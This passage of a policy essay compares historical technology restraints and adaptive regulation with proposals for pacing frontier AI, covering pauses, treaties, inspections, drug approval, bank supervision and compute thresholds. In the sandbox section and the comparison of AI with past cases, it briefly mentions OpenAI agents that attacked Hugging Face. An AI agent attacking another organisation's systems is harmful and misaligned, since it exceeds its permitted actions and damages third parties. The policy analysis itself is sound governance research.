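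But commercial pressure grew quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones for weeks after discovering the breach before destroying them. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules, which covered natural DNA, by building an insulin gene from chemicals. This was a good result for the regulators, because a gene whose sequence the company had chosen could not contain an unknown virus.

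The pause changed how laboratories worked, but it probably did not prevent a disaster. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that the fears at Asilomar appear to have been greatly overstated, and the NIH relaxed many of its rules as evidence accumulated. *Germline Gene Therapy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and blames the scientists at Asilomar for exaggerating the risk and causing a long, damaging moratorium. The pause lasted only seven months, which is not long, though the restrictions that followed delayed some research for years. Nobody knew in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and finding out more was worth a delay of a few months.

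### Gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn which natural changes to watch for. After two teams created bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. Herzog and Parson consider the pause less effective than the recombinant DNA moratorium because it favoured the researchers' own interests too much. Outsiders thought the resulting safety controls were lax, and became more worried.

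In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused federal funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects individually.

The pause applied only to federal funding for research such as making flu viruses more contagious. Officials could see from a grant application what a laboratory planned to do, but they had no comparable view of research funded by companies or foreign governments. This kind of work offers little direct profit, so most of it depends on public funding, and a funding pause can stop much of it. The pause certainly delayed some projects, but it is unknown whether it prevented an accident. The reviews that replaced it covered only a handful of projects in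 their first years.

Over 12 years, American policy on gain-of-function research has gone from a pause to individual reviews to a ban, without the two sides agreeing on how large the risk was. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad. Earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens, but the new policy covers any biological agent if the work could produce certain dangerous results. Institutions that break it could lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

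### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's DNA can change what the resulting person passes on to their children. CRISPR, a method biologists developed in 2012, made such editing much easier. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it, but they had no power to enforce this.

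In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. According to BioEdge, some Western scientists had known about the work, and some had collaborated on it. The public found out only after the birth. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

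In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on human germline editing until governments agreed on a framework (Yeager, *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*). Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, preferred strict regulation. She objected that a moratorium had no fixed length and offered no route to responsible use. Critics of an AI halt often make the same objection.

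No other scientist has publicly claimed to have produced edited babies, so the restraint has mostly held. But few people want the procedure, because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and a healthy one implanted, and because the early editing methods often damaged chromosomes. Low demand probably explains more of the restraint than any summit statement does, though the prison sentence may have discouraged imitators.

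Better methods will put more pressure on the restraint around embryo editing. *Human Possibilities*, a newsletter, describes a June 2026 preprint in which Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited disease-related genes in embryos with far less chromosomal damage. Egli said the work was nowhere near ready for patients. The biologist Paul Knoepfler renewed his call for a temporary moratorium later that month.

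### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has 188 member states. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system, partly because vaccine factories and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly violated it for most of two decades. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

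The treaty did not cause the main American decision either, because President Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. This is encouraging, but states may also have held back because such weapons are hard to aim and could infect the attacker's own population. The treaty may have deterred smaller countries by making these weapons disreputable. It clearly failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted them and expected to get away with it.

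### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, then started again in 1961 as relations worsened. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without inspections that the two sides could not agree on.

In the early 1990s the Soviet Union, France and the United States each announced a moratorium on nuclear testing. France resumed testing in 1995 but stopped again after international protests. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996. It has never come into force because 44 named countries must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and since then only North Korea has openly done so. Herzog and Parson think the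 voluntary moratoria made the treaties easier to negotiate, by showing that countries could stop testing, and created a norm against testing that survived without a binding law.

Demand for nuclear tests also fell, because the Cold War was ending and countries with enough data could maintain their weapons using computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45. According to experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), new American tests would lead other countries to test too, giving them a chance to catch up. A freeze therefore favors the country that is ahead, which makes it harder to persuade others to agree.

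The international monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that level, countries could cheat or be falsely accused of cheating. American officials accuse China of muffling a small test in 2020 by holding it in a large underground cavity (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China denies this, and a Washington think tank found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to get better at recognising such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

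President Trump ordered a resumption of American nuclear testing in October 2025. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the government had still not decided what tests to hold. If the moratorium collapses, suspicion about explosions too small to detect reliably will be one of the reasons. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if small violations could not be detected reliably.

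### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects several lessons, including that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China has raised much the same objection to Amodei's plan for pacing AI development while keeping export controls.

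The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered a more practical bargain. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons but promised not to help others get any and to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure uranium and plutonium at civilian sites and use seals and cameras to check that none goes missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this combination of binding promises and technical inspection one of the best precedents for AI.

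International nuclear inspections work much better at declared sites than at secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

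Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Some countries never wanted them, and others relied on American protection or gave way to American pressure. Countries with little interest in a bomb were also more willing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for that difference in a 2016 study and still found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore the best of these examples of a rule restraining something that governments really wanted, though alliances and threats also contributed a lot.

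### How often restraint works

A few famous cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint, though many need more research. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) says that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. They also gave up radiological "death dust" and a proposed bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

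He argues that we underestimate restraint because everyone remembers the weapons that countries built, while the ones they rejected are recorded only in archives. People may also assume that a technology was never workable when officials gave it up because of risk or a treaty. These are good points, but his list has the opposite bias. It includes only cases in which somebody held back, so it cannot give a success rate. 160 successes would be impressive out of 200 attempts at restraint but would mean little out of 20,000.

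Motives are also hard to establish. Maas cites the electric car, which he says lost the American market early in the twentieth century because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The limited range of early batteries explains the loss at least as well, and if that was the cause, the electric car is not an example of restraint.

AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The group finds cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, so they are not a random sample either. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated, along with a longer set of merely plausible ones.

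Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses the three:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- Safety rules made American nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build, and some countries banned nuclear power altogether.
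- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical rules and norms stood in the way.

These sums are enormous, but Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone in particular was tempted by them. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by selling its doses a month earlier. An AI company, however, can charge for a better model as soon as it releases one. The three cases are therefore better evidence that norms and regulators can block something useful to society than that they can block something very profitable to a company.

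### What AI shares with these cases

The table compares the restraints by the features that seem to matter most. It lists nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons separately because different countries were capable of each.

| Restraint | Who could have carried on | What they stood to gain | Could outsiders see a breach? | How long it lasted | What ended or broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
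| Recombinant DNA moratorium | A few skilled laboratories | Discoveries, and later large profits | Often, in a small field | Seven months | Agreed safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Laboratories with other funding | Knowledge, but little direct profit | Only in federally funded work | Three years | Project reviews, then a funding ban in 2026 |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Little, while embryo testing works | Usually only after a birth | Since 2015 | He broke it in 2018, but it mostly holds |
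| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | Little for most nuclear powers | Rarely | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union broke it secretly |
| Nuclear test moratoria | Nuclear-armed states | Less once they had enough data | Yes, except for small tests | 1958–61, and since the 1990s for most | Cold War tension ended the first |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dozens of industrial states | A great deal for states with strong enemies | Usually at declared sites | Since 1970 | North Korea left, but it mostly holds |

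Frontier AI has some of the features that made restraint easier for other technologies. Few companies train the most capable models, much as few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. These companies need many advanced chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from a few specialised factories that governments can monitor. AI has also had warning incidents. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and of infecting volunteers still cite old disasters, and the Hugging Face attack may similarly influence AI policy, although it did little damage.

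Past bans differ from a halt to AI development in ways that matter at least as much as the similarities. Barnett and Scher point out that past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before anyone needs to stop developing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a new technology early. But that ban deprived armies of very little, because they had plenty of other weapons.

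Early profits also create supporters for developing a technology further. *Paths Untaken* notes that governments found it easier to drop projects that would take a long time, might not succeed, earned nothing in the meantime and belonged to a single institution. AI companies can sell each generation of models and use the money to build the next. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Some AI companies paused in 2026, but for weeks or months, closer in length to the recombinant DNA moratorium than to the decades of nuclear restraint.

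Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb, because a model's weights can be duplicated on ordinary storage drives, while a country that wants more plutonium has to produce it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and let inspectors account for the material, but *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that verifying the deletion of every copy of a dangerous model would be prohibitively difficult. A ban on AI would therefore have to take effect before training.

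A nuclear reactor under construction is also fairly easy to spot, while forbidden AI training is hard to tell from ordinary computing. AI resembles biology in this respect, since the same laboratory can serve medicine or war, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on promises in such a field. AI inspectors can at least count chips, while biological inspectors have little comparable to count.

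Past bans could also do good despite some failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did a great deal of good even though North Korea built a bomb. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so restraining most developers would not be enough. This risk matters most for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A temporary limit on the leading companies could still give safety researchers useful time even with some cheating.

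Past agreements offer less guidance on when to end restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most deal only with how one country may leave. That is reasonable for a ban on germ warfare, which nobody expects to want lifted, but most supporters of pacing want more capable AI eventually. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a better model for them, because its organisers planned from the start to meet, assess the risks and decide which experiments could resume.

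## Regulation that keeps up with changing technology

Regulators can decide in advance when they will re-examine a rule and how they will collect the evidence to judge it. Researchers call this planned adaptation, and it can apply to ordinary rules as well as moratoria. It reduces the pacing problem without slowing the technology, but a limit on AI development would need it too, because any threshold Congress chose today would soon be out of date.

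### How often American regulators revise their rules

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that routinely update old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They collected 32 initiatives and checked whether each had really happened, whether it had changed the substance of any rules, and whether anyone had gathered new evidence for the purpose. Only five passed: those for air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

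Six of the others were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without finding out how the old ones had worked. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

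The survey is good evidence that a promise to review a rule means little by itself. But the search was informal and covered only the United States, so five out of 32 can't be treated as a success rate. The survey also shows only whether agencies revised their rules, not whether the revisions made anyone safer.

The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. Agency staff summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit. For airborne particles, Congress also funded ten years of research to inform later reviews.

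These reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. It first limited the total amount of particles in the air. When studies linked smaller particles to most of the harm, it switched to limiting particles below 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those below 2.5. An AI law might need a similar change if, for example, training compute stopped being a useful guide to capability.

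Even in this programme, the EPA missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation had usually come from outside the agency, often from Congress. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided what to do about it. Reviews also depended on funding. Experts reviewed human nutrition standards about every five years until the National Institutes of Health ended its core funding in 1995. After that, they did so only when they could find enough sponsors.

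Agencies have understandable reasons to resist revising their rules. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, and reopening old decisions takes staff away from new ones. Companies may also prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol without a new treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. The original agreement would have halved industrialised countries' use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries, with more time for developing countries.

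They could move this quickly because the treaty distinguishes between adjustments and amendments. An adjustment tightens the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers. If members cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The decision then binds every member without ratification by national parliaments, normally six months after formal notice, under a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

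Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years. *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997), by the Meeting of the Parties, cites these assessments as the basis for its changes. The 1992 adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the vote, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

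According to the United Nations, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

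Substitutes made the treaty easier to accept. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The limits also encouraged companies to develop replacements, because the market for CFCs would shrink. Many manufacturers moved to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to limit those too.

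An AI company that gave up a more capable general model would have no equally good product to sell in its place, although specialised models could serve some of its customers. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect than a secret training run, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not AI training. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase this way and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

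The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for updating a limit on AI that countries have already accepted, though a weak one for persuading them to accept a limit in the first place. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold by vote and require ratification only for new kinds of restriction.

### Aviation's two sources of safety knowledge

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Certification cannot catch every flaw, so a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates every civil aviation accident. The board cannot change the rules, but it can recommend changes. McCray and colleagues report that it has made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and that the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them. Congress made the board independent of the Department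 of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for much the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents and shared the lessons across the industry. Pilots can report to NASA more freely than to the FAA because NASA cannot punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

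Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a 39-fold improvement, with the risk halving about every nine years. Regulation cannot account for all of this improvement, because better engines, navigation and training also contributed.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in certification. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and a congressional investigation found that important FAA staff did not know. Homeland Security Newswire says pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide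 the aircraft's limitations.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Soon afterwards, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The United States grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had.

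Regulators have to delegate some work when a company knows far more about its product than the government does, and this is at least as true of AI. But the employees who do that work need protection from their employer, and the regulator needs to be told about late design changes. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tried to ensure both. The FAA's delay after the first crash was a different failure, because by then the agency had evidence of the danger and the power to act.

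### Approving drugs before the evidence is complete

Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. It accepts evidence of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a broader version called adaptive licensing, in which regulators first approve a drug for limited groups of patients, then adjust the licence as they learn from medical records. Governments could allow the release of AI models in the same way, with restrictions that they loosen or tighten as evidence arrives.

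Patients have gained from faster approval. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average.

However, the confirmatory evidence often arrives late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021. Manufacturers had a median of 3.5 years to finish. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late, and 24 of those were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years after the deadline.

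A more favourable study, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, reports that 22 of 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation were on time. But 12 of those 22 were on time only because their schedules had changed.

The FDA sometimes grants full approval without proof of a clinical benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 approved uses of cancer drugs, each with at least five years of follow-up. Trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of them, yet the FDA had fully approved 63%, often on the basis of another early sign of benefit. Manufacturers had withdrawn 22%, and trials for the remaining 15% were still running. In the FDA's defence, longer survival can be hard to demonstrate, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets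 worse.

Withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing to approve it, because once it is on sale, patients want it and the company earns money from it. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight approved uses outside cancer for which trials failed to confirm a benefit. Three later received full approval based on other trials. Only one left the market because of its failed trial, and the withdrawal took more than 11 years.

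In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Patients in the trials produced less than 1% of the normal amount of a missing protein, although key FDA staff thought a benefit would be reasonably likely only at about 10%. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, its manufacturer was still selling the drug in April 2026 without confirmatory data.

At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw drugs faster. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that cancer drugs won full approval sooner when the trial had already begun. An early start also helps with recruitment, since fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug without it.

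Withdrawals have become more common too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 for cancer drugs since 2021, many of them before the new law, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. The average time to withdrawal of a cancer drug fell from 9.5 years in 1992 to 2013 to 3.2 years in 2014 to 2024. Part of that fall may only reflect how recent some approvals are, because a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn. But the situation is improving overall. Friends of Cancer Research, which supports the programme, reports in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* that 79% of the approvals still awaiting confirmation are less than five years old.

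If governments approved AI models provisionally, they would probably meet the same problems. Companies would have little reason to hurry with tests that might lead to a product's withdrawal, and customers would object to losing a model they relied on. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by requiring the follow-up study to start before release, and by making approval lapse if the results did not arrive.

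### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei modelled his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors. At a large American bank, government supervisors meet managers frequently, read internal reports and examine how the bank controls its risks. They can order the bank to fix a problem, and can fine it or restrict its growth if it does not.

It is difficult to measure whether this works, because supervisors spend the most time on the largest and riskiest banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) therefore compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that rank lower in other districts. The Fed supervises banks through 12 regional districts, and the biggest banks in each get extra attention even if they would be unremarkable elsewhere. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), reported that supervisors spend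 15 to 50% more hours on the top five banks in a district than on similar banks outside the top five.

Banks that got more attention from supervisors had a roughly 15 to 25% lower share of loans in serious arrears. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that this protected a bank about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The more closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

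This is some of the best evidence that supervision from inside can reduce risk cheaply. But the largest bank in a district might differ from its match in ways the researchers could not observe, such as facing less competition. They also had to study everyday risks, because large banks fail too rarely to compare. Measuring the effect of evaluators on AI catastrophes would be difficult for the same reason.

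Silicon Valley Bank shows how supervision can fail. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the bank collapsed.

The Federal Reserve Board's review (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not done enough about the problems they found. In November 2021, 16 months before the collapse, they had criticised its preparations for a loss of funding. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* describes the review as a damning account of supervisors who were too slow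 to act.

According to KQED, the review also criticised a shift towards less assertive supervision and changes made in 2019 that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny. Silicon Valley Bank grew too large for the level of supervision it was getting, as a fast-growing AI company might. Closer access to the bank would not have solved the main problem, because supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses and had the power to demand changes.

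### What regulatory sandboxes have shown

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first in 2015. It chooses firms with a real innovation that could benefit consumers, gives each one a restricted licence and a case officer, and normally lets it test for six months. The firm then reports the results and can apply for a full licence. The regulator sees new products before they reach the mass market.

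In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied how the British sandbox affected fundraising by companies. The sandbox admitted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already inside with those that entered later. They also compared participants with similar firms that never took part. In both comparisons, entering the sandbox was associated with raising about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000. The chance of raising any capital rose by 50%.

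Smaller and younger firms benefited most, while firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law benefited less. This suggests that the sandbox reassured investors and helped inexperienced managers understand the rules. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also finds that participants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. But the regulator picks promising firms, and even careful matching may not fully remove that advantage.

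None of these results shows that the sandbox made finance safer, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability. The evidence therefore supports using sandboxes to help new companies through regulation, which could reduce the advantage that AI safety rules give to large companies, but it doesn't support using them to contain dangerous models. Testing a payments app with only 500 customers limits the harm to roughly those customers, but a customer limit would not have contained the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had no customers.

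### Laws that expire

Legislators can force themselves to reconsider a law by giving it an expiry date, often called a sunset clause. A 1992 law lets the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for its reviewers. It expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, often changing other drug rules in the same bill. Almost nobody wants it to lapse, because companies would then wait longer for decisions.

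Expiry can also end a rule that most legislators want to keep. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because a single senator blocked quick passage of an extension. The House had just approved it by 409 votes to 1. These two cases cannot show how sunset clauses usually work, but they suggest that expiry works best when both sides would lose something if the rule lapsed. If a speed limit on AI research expired automatically, its opponents would only have to prevent a vote to end it. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the limit permanent and letting an agency revise the numbers.

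### Response times and AI's rate of change

The table compares how long these devices took to respond. The last column shows how much METR's time horizon for AI tasks would grow in that time if it doubled every four months.

| Device | Example | What it needed | Time | Growth in AI's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Air quality limits | An outside mandate, independent scientists and research money | At least 5 years per cycle | About 33,000-fold |
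| Delegated technical limits | 1992 changes to the Montreal Protocol | Advance agreement that a vote would bind everyone | 10 months from vote to effect | About 6-fold |
| Incident data | Grounding of the 737 MAX | Open reporting and a regulator willing to act | 135 days after the first crash | About 2-fold |
| Provisional approval | Withdrawal of cancer drugs | A follow-up trial already under way and power to withdraw | 3.2 years on average | About 800-fold |
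| Resident supervision | Silicon Valley Bank | Willingness to enforce warnings | 16 months, without success | 16-fold |
| Supervised testing | British financial sandbox | Customers few enough to protect | 6 months per test | About 3-fold |
| Automatic expiry | FDA fees | A lapse that would hurt both sides | 5 years | About 33,000-fold |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, so the five-year figures are not forecasts. But even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, so a review cycle designed for air pollution is much too slow for AI.

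Legislators could schedule reviews more often, but the EPA struggled to complete a review within five years. They would do better to tie at least some reviews to events, such as a serious incident or a specified rise in the capability of the best model. Reviews would then become more frequent if AI development sped up, and officials would not waste time on them if it stalled. The agency would need permanent staff and funding for this, as accident investigators have, because it could not predict when the next review would begin.

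The quicker responses in the table also relied on existing powers. The FAA could ground an aircraft as soon as it decided to, and the members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed in 1987 how they would tighten its limits. An AI agency that had to ask Congress for a new law each time would be much slower, however good its evidence was.

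## Which measures still work as AI becomes more capable

Frequent reviews keep a rule's numbers up to date, but some measures stop working for reasons that a new number cannot fix. A measure scales if it still works when:

- AI systems are more capable than the people who oversee them;
- the same capability costs much less;
- many more people have it;
- events move faster than officials do.

Hardly any measure passes on all four counts, but a measure can be useful without doing so. A waiting period for three leading companies may be worth having even if it will do nothing once thousands of others can build the same models. But legislators need a rough idea of how long each measure will work, and a replacement ready for when it stops working.

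### How fast compute thresholds wear out

Most thresholds in AI law count training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and President Biden's executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until Trump revoked it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Compute is easy to measure, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms and training data improve. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that once took *C* operations will take, after *t* years,

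*C* / *r*ᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train can be matched after two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, matching it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold when it compares individual models, but the comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The rate is hard to estimate because developers often keep their training compute secret,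 benchmarks become uninformative once models score near the top, and most estimates leave out much of the gain from further training of the base model.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing model falls sixtyfold each year. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That makes sixtyfold a poor measure of progress at the most efficient companies. But a regulator who wants to know how soon others could copy a dangerous model needs a measure of catch-up progress, and the first model to reach a capability may well be inefficient.
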